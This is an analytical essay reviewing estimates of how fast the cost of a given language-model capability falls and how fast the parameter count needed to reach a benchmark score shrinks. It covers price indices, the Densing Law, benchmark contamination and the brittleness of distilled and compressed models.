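Several other studies that adjust for quality, or at least group similar models together, also find that prices fall much less than 13-fold a year. The steepest fall among them is 71% a year, or 3.4-fold, in the hedonic index of Zhang and colleagues. Their regression adjusts for a model's capability and speed, how much text it can handle, whether it is a reasoning model and whether its weights are open. It also gives more weight to models with higher token sales.

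The OECD, an organization of mostly high-income countries, publishes its own quality-adjusted price index, created by André, Bétin and colleagues. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) reports a fall of about 80% in two years, which is 58% a year if we date it from March 2023 to January 2025. An update in the OECD's June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, gives a fall of nearly 80% from January 2024 to April 2026, or about 51% a year.

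According to the OECD's *AIKoD data*, a note on the underlying database, the organization measures quality as an average over several benchmarks. Its price measure weights input three times as heavily as output and adjusts for reasoning tokens that customers pay for but do not see. When several companies host the same model, the database records the average of their prices. A new host that undercuts the others therefore lowers the recorded price only slightly, even though a buyer could get the full saving by switching.

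In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) uses 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 to fit a separate trend to each of three price tiers: economy (under $0.50 per million input tokens), middle ($0.50 to $5) and flagship (above $5). Prices halve every 1.10 years in the economy tier (a fall of 47% a year) and every 1.55 years in the middle tier (36% a year). The flagship tier has almost no trend, with time explaining only 3% of the variation in price. The fits for the other two tiers are also weak, with time explaining 19% and 31% of the variation.

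Sorting models by price largely determines this result. If the successor to a $10 flagship model costs $4, it is counted in the middle tier and doesn't lower the flagship trend. Du also reports a 600-fold fall from GPT-3 at $60 in 2020 to Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10 in 2025, or about 4-fold a year. No tier's trend could include that fall, since it starts in the top tier and ends in the bottom one. Du also applies the tiers inconsistently, using GPT-4 at $30 both as an example of a flagship model and as the start of the typical middle-tier price path. The tiers track what sellers charge in different parts of the market, so they provide little information about the price of a fixed level of capability.

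In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) track only the launch prices of leading models. These prices fell 24.5% a year from March 2023 to March 2026, with an interval from a 46% fall to a 6% rise. When they divide each price by the model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the fall is 38.5% a year. They excluded DeepSeek R1, a very cheap model released in January 2025, because they regarded its price as a one-time competitive shock, but launches like this are how a given capability gets cheaper for buyers.

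Dividing by the score makes the result depend on where the scale puts zero, which nothing about the models determines. This problem is more basic than the spacing of Zhu's scale. The index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the calculation treats GPT-5 as 15% better. If 100 points were subtracted from every score, the two would score 30 and 50, and GPT-5 would count as 67% better. Zhu's regression avoids this particular problem because adding a constant to every capability score leaves the month effects unchanged.

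| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | Each model's own price | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% | 1.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, matched-model | Each model's own price, all models equal | February 2024 to October 2026 | 14% | 1.2 |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Launch prices of leading models, divided by capability | March 2023 to March 2026 | 38.5% | 1.6 |
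| Zhu, hedonic | All models, at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% | 1.7 |
| Du, economy tier | Models under $0.50 | 2020 to 2026 | 47% | 1.9 |
| OECD | Language models, adjusted for quality | January 2024 to April 2026 | 51% | 2.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, hedonic | All models, weighted by tokens sold | February 2024 to October 2026 | 71% | 3.4 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | Since 2023 | 92% | 13 |

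### What explains the gap with 13-fold a year?

In logarithms, a 13-fold annual fall is 2.56 a year, about five times Zhu's 0.51. Little of this gap comes from tracking the average model instead of the cheapest one, at least when we measure price per token. Zhu also constructed series that follow only the cheapest models at a given capability, and these fall by 0.46 and 0.84 a year, or 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold. Even the faster one closes only about a sixth of the gap.

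The choice of models may matter more. Zhu's main index gives every model equal weight, including old ones that few people still buy. In the three-model market, if everyone stops buying B once C arrives and we drop B from the second month, the hedonic fall rises from 24% to 46%. Zhu could test weighting on only 56 models, for 2025 alone. The index for those models falls 7-fold a year with equal weights and more than 21-fold when the weights reflect each model's share of tokens. Both falls are larger than any in Zhu's main results, and the 13-fold estimate lies between them. But the sample is small and the regression is of a different type, so they indicate only that weighting can make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues find a 71% fall with token weights, against Zhu's 40% without them, which also suggests that weighting by use produces a larger fall, although the two studies also differ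 in period, market and method.

The difference in time periods is a weaker explanation. Zhu's index covers 18 months, seven of them without any fall, while the 13-fold average covers three years. But the CatalystNeuro article estimates that the cost of a given capability fell 30-fold in the year to August 2026, which includes all seven flat months. Zhu's estimated fall is also slower when earlier data is included. A single regression on all the data from February 2024 gives a fall of 0.26 a year, half the main estimate. The period could still account for some of the gap, because GPT-5.6 Luna, the endpoint of the 725-fold example, came out only at the end of Zhu's data.

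Threshold studies also start counting when a model first reaches a score, which is when costs fall fastest, while a price index covers models of all ages and abilities. Starting then must raise threshold studies' estimates of the decline somewhat, but even for scores first reached two years earlier, Roodman and Bye find that costs fall 4.7-fold a year. That is a rate of 1.55 in natural logarithms, three times Zhu's.

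The two studies also define capability differently. A cheap model can reach 75% on GPQA Diamond but do poorly on other tests, and it would then score lower on Zhu's composite scale than the older model it is supposed to match. The price of broad capability could therefore fall more slowly than the price of a given score on one test. Zhu's data do not show whether capability is one quantity or several, and neither study measures how much the difference in definitions affects the comparison.

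The remaining difference is that some studies measure the price per token and others the cost per task. The 13-fold figure is for cost per question, so it includes any savings from using fewer tokens. If this alone explained the gap between that figure and Zhu's cheapest-model series, the number of tokens needed for a given score would have to fall six- to eightfold every year. The unit can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier threshold studies used prices per token and still found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

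None of the intervals in Zhu's per-task series extends as far as a 5-fold annual fall, but the series leave out too many record-setting models to confirm or refute the 13-fold rate. They include only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest way to reach a score in Epoch AI's data between April 2025 and July 2026, or 54 of 578 cases if each model is counted once for every month it held that position. A proper test would need monthly token counts for the missing models, and Artificial Analysis began publishing such counts only in mid-2026.

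## How fast has the model size needed for a given score shrunk?

The number of parameters, unlike price, does not depend on profit margins or the cost of chips, so it is a more direct measure of how much models have improved. The best-known estimate comes from *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company ModelBest. It found that the number of parameters needed to match the best open-weight models of the day halves roughly every three months.

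The December 2024 preprint on the "Densing Law" covers 29 models and estimates that the model size needed for a given score halves every 3.3 months. The version that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in November 2025 covers 51 models, released between February 2023 and April 2025, and estimates a halving time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. These halving times correspond to annual reductions by factors of 12.4 and 10.8, respectively. The slope in the preprint's main text is slightly steeper than the one in its summary and implies a halving time of 95 days, or an annual reduction by a factor of 14.

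### How the estimate works

A model's capability density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match the model's score, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3. The reference models have a density of 1 by definition.

Nobody has a reference model of every size, so Xiao and colleagues trained six small ones, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and extrapolated from them. All six share one design and one body of training text. The researchers trained them on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter and measured their loss on the benchmark questions. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, so a better model has a lower loss. The answer here includes the reasoning that leads to it, which GPT-4o wrote for every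 question.

The first formula predicts loss from size and training data:

L = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other four symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the data.

The second formula turns loss into a benchmark score. Most of the reference models are too small to do better than guessing, so the researchers added stronger open models and fitted an S-shaped curve:

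S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d

Here d is roughly the score from guessing, c + d is the highest possible score, and l is the loss at the midpoint of the curve. The constant γ is negative, so the score rises as the loss falls. Xiao and colleagues fitted this curve to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and it then predicted the scores of two much larger models well.

To find a model's density, they run both formulas backwards. They start with its score, find the matching loss, and then find the size at which a reference model trained on D₀ = 1 trillion tokens would have that loss:

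matching loss = l − (1/γ) × ln(c / (S − d) − 1)

reference size = ((matching loss − b × D₀^(−β)) / a)^(−1/α)

density = reference size / actual size

As an example with invented constants, suppose the first formula is L = 0.4/√N + 0.2 at 1 trillion tokens, where N is the number of parameters in billions. Suppose also that a model with 4 billion parameters gets a score that corresponds to a loss of 0.3 on the S-shaped curve. A reference model would need 16 billion parameters to reach that loss, since 0.4/√16 + 0.2 = 0.3. The model's density is therefore 16/4, or 4.

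Xiao and colleagues apply the method to five benchmarks: MMLU, a set of logic problems, a set of competition mathematics problems and two sets of short programming exercises. They then take the highest density reached by each date and fit the line

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

where t is the number of days since Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023. That model had a density below 0.1. Two of the densest models in the preprint, Google's Gemma 2 9B and the team's own MiniCPM-3-4B, reached about 3.

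The preprint also compares two models directly, without using reference models. MiniCPM-1-2.4B came out on February 1, 2024, 127 days after Mistral 7B, and matched or beat it with about 35% of the parameters. A halving time of 95 days would give 40%.

The line explains 91% of the variation in the logarithm of record density, but a series of records can only rise, so any upward line will fit it fairly well.

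### From 70 billion parameters to 6.5 billion

At the journal version's rate of a 10.8-fold reduction per year, a score that takes 70 billion parameters today would take about 6.5 billion a year from now. At two bytes per parameter, the memory needed to store them would drop from 140 gigabytes to 13.

Over three years, this rate would give a 1,250-fold reduction, so a model with 56 million parameters could match the 70-billion-parameter score. That is absurd, because most of the reference models do no better than guessing, and several of them have more than 56 million parameters. A commonly quoted version of the law implies a reduction of only about twofold a year. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) illustrates it with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. The size needed for a given score probably falls more slowly as the score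 gets older, as the price does.

The arithmetic also depends on models of very different sizes being able to reach the same density. Tsinghua University describes this as the work's core hypothesis, that fully trained models built by the same process should be equally dense whatever their size. The preprint's own data fit this poorly. Llama 3.1 405B was among the strongest open models of its time but not among the densest, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers can rarely afford to train such a large model fully. Of the small models in the preprint that were made by compressing larger ones, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than the model it came from. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, for example, were both less dense than Llama 3.1 8B.

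### The choice of reference model

Density is relative to the reference models, so it depends heavily on the choice to train them on 1 trillion tokens. Adding parameters shrinks only the first term of the first formula, so no reference model, however large, can have a loss below the second term, b × D₀^(−β). A commenter on the *Densing Law of LLMs* page on the forum LessWrong made this point about models trained on 18 trillion tokens, which a reference model limited to 1 trillion can hardly match by being bigger.

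In the example above, the floor is 0.2. A loss of 0.3 corresponds to a reference model with 16 billion parameters, and a loss of 0.21 to one with 1.6 trillion. For a loss of 0.2 or below, the formula gives no parameter count.

The floor affects density's growth rate as well as its level. Suppose an older and a newer model of the same size have losses of 0.5 and 0.3. With the floor at 0.2, their reference sizes are 1.8 billion and 16 billion, so density has grown 9-fold. If the researchers had assumed more training data and the floor were 0.15, the same two models would have reference sizes of 1.3 billion and 7.1 billion, and density would have grown only 5.4-fold. Newer models have had an increasing advantage over the fixed reference because they are trained on more data. The first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

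The density estimates also rely on a long extrapolation. The largest reference model was trained on at most about 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the assumed trillion. A density of 3 for Gemma 2 9B means that a reference model would need about 27 billion parameters to match its score, over 30 times as many as the largest one Xiao and colleagues trained. I therefore trust the direction and rapid pace of the trend much more than the difference between 3.3 and 3.5 months.

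### Falling costs and better chips

Xiao and colleagues infer from the law that the cost of running a model with a given score falls exponentially, because a smaller model needs less computation. As evidence, they cite GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which outperformed it for 7.5 cents by August 2024. The price fell 267-fold, halving every 2.6 months. This was faster than the growth in density, and they attribute the difference to better software for serving models.

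The rate of price decline depends heavily on the starting date. By March 2023, OpenAI was selling GPT-3.5 Turbo for $2, so the first tenfold drop took about three months, in which density would at most have doubled. The later fall from $2 to 7.5 cents was 27-fold over 17 months, or a halving every 3.6 months. This is close to the density trend, but it doesn't show that smaller models caused the fall, since competition and cheaper hardware were also pushing prices down.

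Another corollary combines the law with progress in chips. Xiao and colleagues take from earlier research the estimate that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 2.1 years, or about 767 days. When two quantities grow exponentially, their growth rates add, so the doubling time T of their product follows from

1/T = 1/99 + 1/767

where 99 days is the density doubling time at the rounded slope in the preprint's summary. T comes to 88 days. In other words, the largest reference model whose performance a chip of fixed price can deliver doubles in size every 88 days, or about every 94 days with the journal version's 3.5 months. Density accounts for nearly nine-tenths of this growth, so better chips make little difference to the result. The calculation also uses computing power, although a model has to fit into a device's memory before it can run there at all.

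### Did density grow faster after ChatGPT?

The preprint reports that density grew 50% faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The slope of the line rose from 0.0048 a day before the release to 0.0073 after it, so the doubling time fell from 144 days to 95. In *大模型不再拼“块头”*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* based on an interview with Xiao, Zhang (2025) gives 4.8 and 3.2 months for the published version. Xiao and colleagues attribute the faster growth to a surge in investment and the spread of good open models that researchers could build on.

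The evidence for a change at that moment is thin. The main trend starts with the first Llama because most earlier open models could not get meaningful scores on the chosen benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues had to rely on MMLU alone to extend the trend back to GPT-3 in 2020. The preprint's text gives neither the number of models on each side of the break nor a margin of error for either slope. Only record-setting models affect a line like this, so the earlier slope may depend on a handful of them.

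They also chose the date of the break for its historical importance instead of estimating it from the data. If density growth had sped up gradually since 2020, two straight lines joined at almost any date would show a steeper second half.

The method itself could produce a gradual acceleration. As a model's loss approaches the floor, each further improvement adds more to its reference size. In the invented example, lowering the loss in equal steps from 0.40 to 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 raises the reference size from 4 billion parameters to 7, 16 and 64 billion. The first step multiplies it by 1.8 and the last by 4. Steady progress in loss would therefore look like accelerating growth in density, especially for recent models trained on far more than 1 trillion tokens.

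The choice of MMLU could also contribute. Its questions were published in 2020, so later models had more chances to be trained on them, and the preprint says some developers mix material resembling test questions into their training data. Density grew quickly after ChatGPT's release, but the data aren't enough to show that the release changed the rate.

### A simpler comparison: PaLM and Phi-3-mini

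Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics about AI, compares the smallest models to score above 60% on MMLU in its 2025 edition, without using reference models. In 2022 the smallest was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. In 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion, or 142 times fewer. Over the two years between them, the required size shrank by a factor of about 12 a year (the square root of 142). It therefore halved every 3.4 months, almost exactly as the densing law predicts.

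The close agreement depends on starting with PaLM, which was far larger than it had to be for that score. In March 2022, a few days before PaLM appeared, DeepMind described Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that scored 67.5% on MMLU. Measured from Chinchilla, the size needed fell 18-fold in 25 months, or about fourfold a year, halving every six months. Neither starting point is typical of a trend, and we can't determine which rate is closer to the truth by comparing two models. Even at the slower rate, a score that needs 70 billion parameters would need about 17 billion a year later.

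### The rate depends on the benchmark

Li's study extends the data to June 2026 and tests the law on a different kind of question. The 1,400 questions in Li's set ask for facts of increasing obscurity, from the capital of Portugal to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. A model can't work out such answers by reasoning, so it must have stored them. Li fitted

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months

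to 100 open-weight models released since September 2023. The estimate of β₁ is 0.149, so doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 percentage points to its accuracy. If density doubled every 3.5 months on this test, models of a fixed size would gain those 4.5 points every 3.5 months, or 1.3 points a month. They actually gained 0.13 points a month, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.33. New models, in other words, knew about as many obscure facts as older ones of the same size.

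Li ran the same regression on scores that developers had published for four standard benchmarks, and the gains differ enormously.

| Benchmark | Models | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 points |

At the last of these rates, the typical GPQA Diamond score for models of a given size would rise by 24 points in a year. These figures don't directly show how fast density grew, because doubling a model's size adds a different number of points on each test. The SimpleQA result also comes from only ten models. Still, it is hard to give a single rate of shrinkage, because the required size fell quickly for tests where reasoning helps and hardly at all for tests of obscure facts.

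Li overstates the result by presenting it as a falsification of the densing law. In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), two researchers who sign themselves Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran an earlier version of the analysis. They found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the scoring code did not match its description in Li's paper. Correcting these faults cut Li's estimate of GPT-5.5's size from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the original paper in about four days and that posting it had been premature.

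However, the trend stayed flat under both ways of scoring and when Benjamin and Lawrence allowed for differences between developers and between model families. They conclude that the law fails for this kind of knowledge, which Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover, but could still hold for other abilities.

They have other reasons to distrust the law, including its tiny reference models. They also ask whether density has risen simply because developers use more and more computation to train small models. Xiao and colleagues partly agree, since they attribute most of the increase to larger and better training data. A user saves the same amount either way, because the cost of running a model depends on its size, not on how long it took to train. But the developer has to spend more on training up front, which offsets part of the saving.

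*Intelligence Density*, an index from the research site AIMultiple, covers 99 models released from February 2023 to October 2026 and divides their benchmark scores by active parameters, training computation and price. With 2023 set at 100, the index reached 155 in 2024, 715 in 2025 and 1,468 in 2026, growing by an average of about 2.4-fold a year. This measure differs from capability density as defined above, because a model that doubles its score at the same size only doubles its ratio of score to size, even if a reference model would need ten times the parameters to do as well.

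The jump in 2025 also coincides with a change of tests. AIMultiple measured that year's growth on a more advanced group of benchmarks, where the average ratio rose 4.6-fold. On the standard group it had used before, the ratio rose only 1.5-fold that year.

### Record-holders and typical models

The densing law describes the densest model available at each date. Most new models are less dense, and the law doesn't specify how far the average one falls behind the record. Li's regression gives every model the same weight, so it measures typical progress. This is another reason it can't directly refute a law about records, although a flat average would be surprising if the record were rising tenfold a year on the same questions.

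The result also depends on which parameters we count. A mixture-of-experts model might have 600 billion parameters in total but only 37 billion active for each token. If a dense reference model would need 300 billion parameters to match its score, the model's density is 0.5 by total parameters and 8.1 by active ones. A developer who switches from dense to mixture-of-experts models can therefore report a large gain in active density even if the new models need at least as much memory as the old ones.

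Total parameters seem to be a better guide to factual knowledge than active parameters. In Li's data, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in mixture-of-experts models' scores, and active parameters explain 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence, who examined a similar gap in the earlier version, think it is partly an artifact, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, so the active count varies little. They also cite a measure from Li's paper that shows a smaller gap. When Li used each count to predict the size of models left out of the calculation, the typical error was 1.49-fold with total parameters and 1.69-fold with active ones. Benjamin and Lawrence nevertheless found that a model with 600 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones holds about as much factual knowledge as a dense model with 600 billion.

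Developers can use higher density to build a better model of the same size, so the leading models don't necessarily keep getting smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that the leading models lost close to nine-tenths of their parameters after GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leaving the largest at around 400 billion, though the sizes of closed models are uncertain. They shrank partly because demand grew rapidly after GPT-4. Among open models, at least, total parameter counts have since risen again. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest in Li's data, has 1.6 trillion parameters, about four times as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

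## Do small models really match the larger ones they are said to equal?

The densing law and the falling price trends are both measured by treating two models as equal once they reach the same benchmark score. Jean-Stanislas Denain warned in a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter that this may overstate the smaller model's ability. Developers make many small models by training them on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. Denain thought that heavily distilled models were more brittle overall and did disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in cost might be an artifact. He considered Epoch AI's own 2025 price study, the source of the 9-fold to 900-fold range, unusually prone to this problem. He still estimated, very roughly, that the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year.

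Denain offered no test of brittleness. Other researchers have run several, but most compare small and large models of the same generation, whereas the claim at issue is that a new small model equals an old large one. A small model can do much worse than its larger contemporaries on a fresh test and still match a large model released two years earlier.

### Have small models seen the questions?

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured how much models gain from having seen a benchmark's questions in training. They had people write 1,205 new problems that closely resemble GSM8K's grade-school mathematics. The new set was no harder for human testers, who solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes.

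Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Microsoft's small Phi models and most Mistral models did consistently worse, while frontier models did about equally well on both sets. Zhang, Da and colleagues think a strong enough model can solve the new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. Frontier developers may also have kept the old questions out of their training data more carefully, but that probably doesn't explain why Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, because Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If the researchers are right, having the old questions in the training data raises a small model's score more than a large one's, because the large model would have got most of them right anyway.

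The small models still did well. Phi-2's score fell 6% on the new problems, but it solved over half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

Deliberate contamination can have a larger effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. It averaged 53% on those benchmarks, compared with 42% for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. On GPQA Diamond, it also beat a version trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples. Developers also deliberately added test questions to the training data of *Gaperon* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter French-English model, which raised its scores to those of leading models. It improved on some tests they had left out as well, by up to 17 points on one set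 of medical questions, so training on test questions can apparently teach some real skill as well as the answers.

Annual mathematics contests provide questions that models could not have trained on beforehand. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Many models did 10% to 20% better on the 2024 problems than their 2025 scores would predict. For QwQ-Preview-32B, a fairly small reasoning model, the excess was about 40%. It was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest.

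Yet a small model also did very well on the 2025 contests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which has 21 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active, averaged 80.4% across four contests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading models earlier that year, averaged 79.5%. Running a contest cost $0.22 with GPT-OSS 20B and $5.02 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI released GPT-OSS after the contests, so it could have trained the model on their problems. Later results from the same project make this explanation less likely. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) now draw new questions from recent research papers and find that a model's scores on editions published before and after its release are almost always very consistent.

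Large models have also been exposed to test questions. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the official solution or exact problem details for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. On *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on the public half of the tasks than on the private half, while open-source models scored 3.8 points higher. The two halves may differ in difficulty, but these scores give no sign that open-source models gained more from exposure. On *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, 47 model configurations rank almost identically on the public and private questions, with a correlation of about 0.97.

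By contrast, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, *how far behind are open models*, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones. This is only indirect evidence about size, because the best open models are not small.

A leak of the size found on GSM8K would mean that small models matched larger ones later than they appeared to, but it would not reverse the trend. By Li's regression, models of a fixed size gain about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, so if leaked questions raised a small model's score by 8 points, models of that size would match the larger model about four months later than the scores suggested. At the densing law's rate, matching it at the earlier date would take a model about 2.2 times the claimed size. The estimated annual rate of shrinkage would be too high only if the inflation had grown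 over time, as it may have on an old test such as MMLU.

### Recognizing an answer and recalling it

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested how much a multiple-choice format, like that of MMLU and GPQA Diamond, affects comparisons between small and large models in *From Small to Large*. They gave 2,576 medical questions to a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers, first with the answer choices and then without.

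Removing the answer choices lowered average accuracy across the twelve models from 82.3% to 50.9%, perhaps partly because some questions make little sense without them. The larger models' average lead grew from 10.1 points to 13.4, and the gap widened in all six pairs. The smaller models got 88% as many questions right as the larger ones with the choices, but only 77% as many without them.

Memorized questions do not seem to explain the larger models' lead. Nananukul and Kejriwal also asked each model to guess the question from the answer choices alone. The strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions and the weakest 9%, as one would expect if strong models had memorized more. But the larger model in a pair was less likely than usual to reconstruct the questions that only it answered correctly.

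A small model can still do well against an older frontier model. Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, compared with 86.1% for GPT-4 in 2023. The two models scored almost the same on the other tests for which Nananukul and Kejriwal list a GPT-4 score. Qwen scored 74.1% and GPT-4 73.7% on Indian entrance exams, and they scored 80.8% and 81.2% respectively on questions about research abstracts. The licensing exam alone would therefore exaggerate the small model's advantage, but even matching GPT-4 is a large change in three years. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not test GPT-4 without answer choices, the condition most likely to reveal a small model's weakness.

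### Facts take up parameters

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many parameters a model needs to store facts. They invented up to 20 million people and wrote short biographies giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Because they chose these details at random, they could calculate exactly how much information each one contained. A birth date picked from 67,200 possibilities contains log₂(67,200), or about 16 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. One person's details total about 47 bits.

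They then trained models of many sizes on the biographies and used each model's accuracy to work out how many bits it had stored. With enough training, models of different sizes and designs all stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, storing the details of a million people takes about 23 million parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

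Real models are unlikely to store facts this efficiently. To reach 2 bits per parameter, a model had to see each fact about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, it stored only 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, the capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Labeling the useful text by source reduced that loss to a factor of two. Better training data could therefore let a small model remember more, up to a limit.

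Developers often compress models to save memory by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which can lower that limit. Allen-Zhu and Li found that 8 bits per parameter preserved the full capacity, while 4 bits cut it by almost two-thirds, to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

New models did about as well as older ones of the same size on Bojie Li's test of obscure facts, which suggests that developers have not found a way to fit more of these facts into a model of a given size. Among open models, size explains 90% of the variation in scores on SimpleQA's factual questions but only 52% on GPQA Diamond. Li's fitted line implies that a typical model with 9 billion parameters would score about 39% on the obscure facts, compared with GPT-4's 68.6%, and several small Qwen models fall below the line. A 9-billion-parameter model can therefore match GPT-4 on medical exams and still answer far fewer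 questions about obscure facts correctly.

Extra reasoning does little to close this gap. It raised scores on Li's test by 2.3 points on average and did not help with the most obscure facts. Distilled models may also try to answer questions when they lack the information. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled reasoning models declined to answer only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended.

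A search tool is a better remedy, since a small model can look up facts it hasn't stored. Li cites earlier work in which looking facts up succeeded where models failed to recall them. But searching adds tokens and time to each task, and it helps only if the model searches when it needs to.

### Long tasks and small changes

Two models with nearly the same score on short questions can differ greatly on long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete half the time is

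H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

H is 34 steps when p is 98%, 69 when p is 99%, and 693 when p is 99.9%. The increase from 98% to 99% would hardly be noticeable on most benchmarks, but here it doubles the length of task a model can finish.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025) use this formula to introduce an experiment on very simple tasks. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and had the model add its number to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning. All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models except the two smallest, which had 4 billion parameters, got the first step right almost every time. The larger models then kept the total correct for many more turns, but even the largest, with 32 billion parameters, was failing more than half the time within 15 turns.

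Training can matter more than size. When DeepSeek-V3 had to answer immediately, it could not complete four steps in one turn, while R1, a version of the same model trained to reason first, completed more than 100. A new small reasoning model might therefore complete more steps than an old large model that doesn't reason. Sinha and colleagues did not compare such a pair, but they found that larger models kept their advantage when all the models could reason.

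Smaller models also seem less consistent on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Google researchers measured whether models stay right across repeated tries and slight changes to a question. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in the 725-fold price example, scored 98.8% at its best but only 28.6% when it had to be right consistently. The stronger GPT-5.6 Terra scored 99.2% and 39.0%. On the stricter measure, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.6% and the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 18.3%. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the differences between models are more informative than the low scores.

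Compressed models show a similar pattern. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, stored models at 4 bits per parameter and compared them with the originals. The compressed models did only 1% to 3% worse at using tools and planning workflows, but 10% to 15% worse on tasks closer to real use, such as simulated science experiments and multi-step work with software tools. A developer who tested only the first kind of task would underestimate how much compression had weakened the model.

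For distilled models, much seems to depend on how developers train them. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025), researchers distilled small Qwen models from three teachers, each with 32 billion parameters. The students had similar benchmark scores, but one teacher's students were worse at recovering from a derailed line of reasoning, and so was that teacher. The researchers had trained the students only on the teachers' correct solutions, so the weakness came from the style of reasoning, not from mistakes in the training data.

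*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes student models that reached a correct intermediate answer, kept rechecking it and then switched to a wrong one. When the teacher model took over from the same point, it stayed correct 89% to 95% of the time. These cases came from students whose distillation had gone badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often distillation fails this way.

One possible cause of this brittleness is a missing stage of training. According to *aiXamine* (2026), modern distillation has two stages. The student first imitates text written by the teacher, then writes its own text and learns from the teacher's corrections. The small open models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 went through only the first stage. This made them overconfident, and slight changes to a question could change their answers. If this explanation is right, better training could fix much of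 the problem without making the model larger. A small model can be robust in some respects, since the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 ranked among the top four models in aiXamine's own evaluation of safety and security, alongside GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5.

It is hard to judge how common brittleness is, because most distillation studies measure only how much of the teacher's performance the student keeps on the main test. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) criticizes the field for this.

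### Which tasks need fewer parameters, and is there a minimum?

The evidence that smaller models can now match earlier frontier models is strongest for mathematics and other problems that a model can work out from the question. Small models have matched much larger ones on newly written problems, so the presence of test problems in training data can explain only part of their progress. It is clearer that the required size is falling than exactly how fast.

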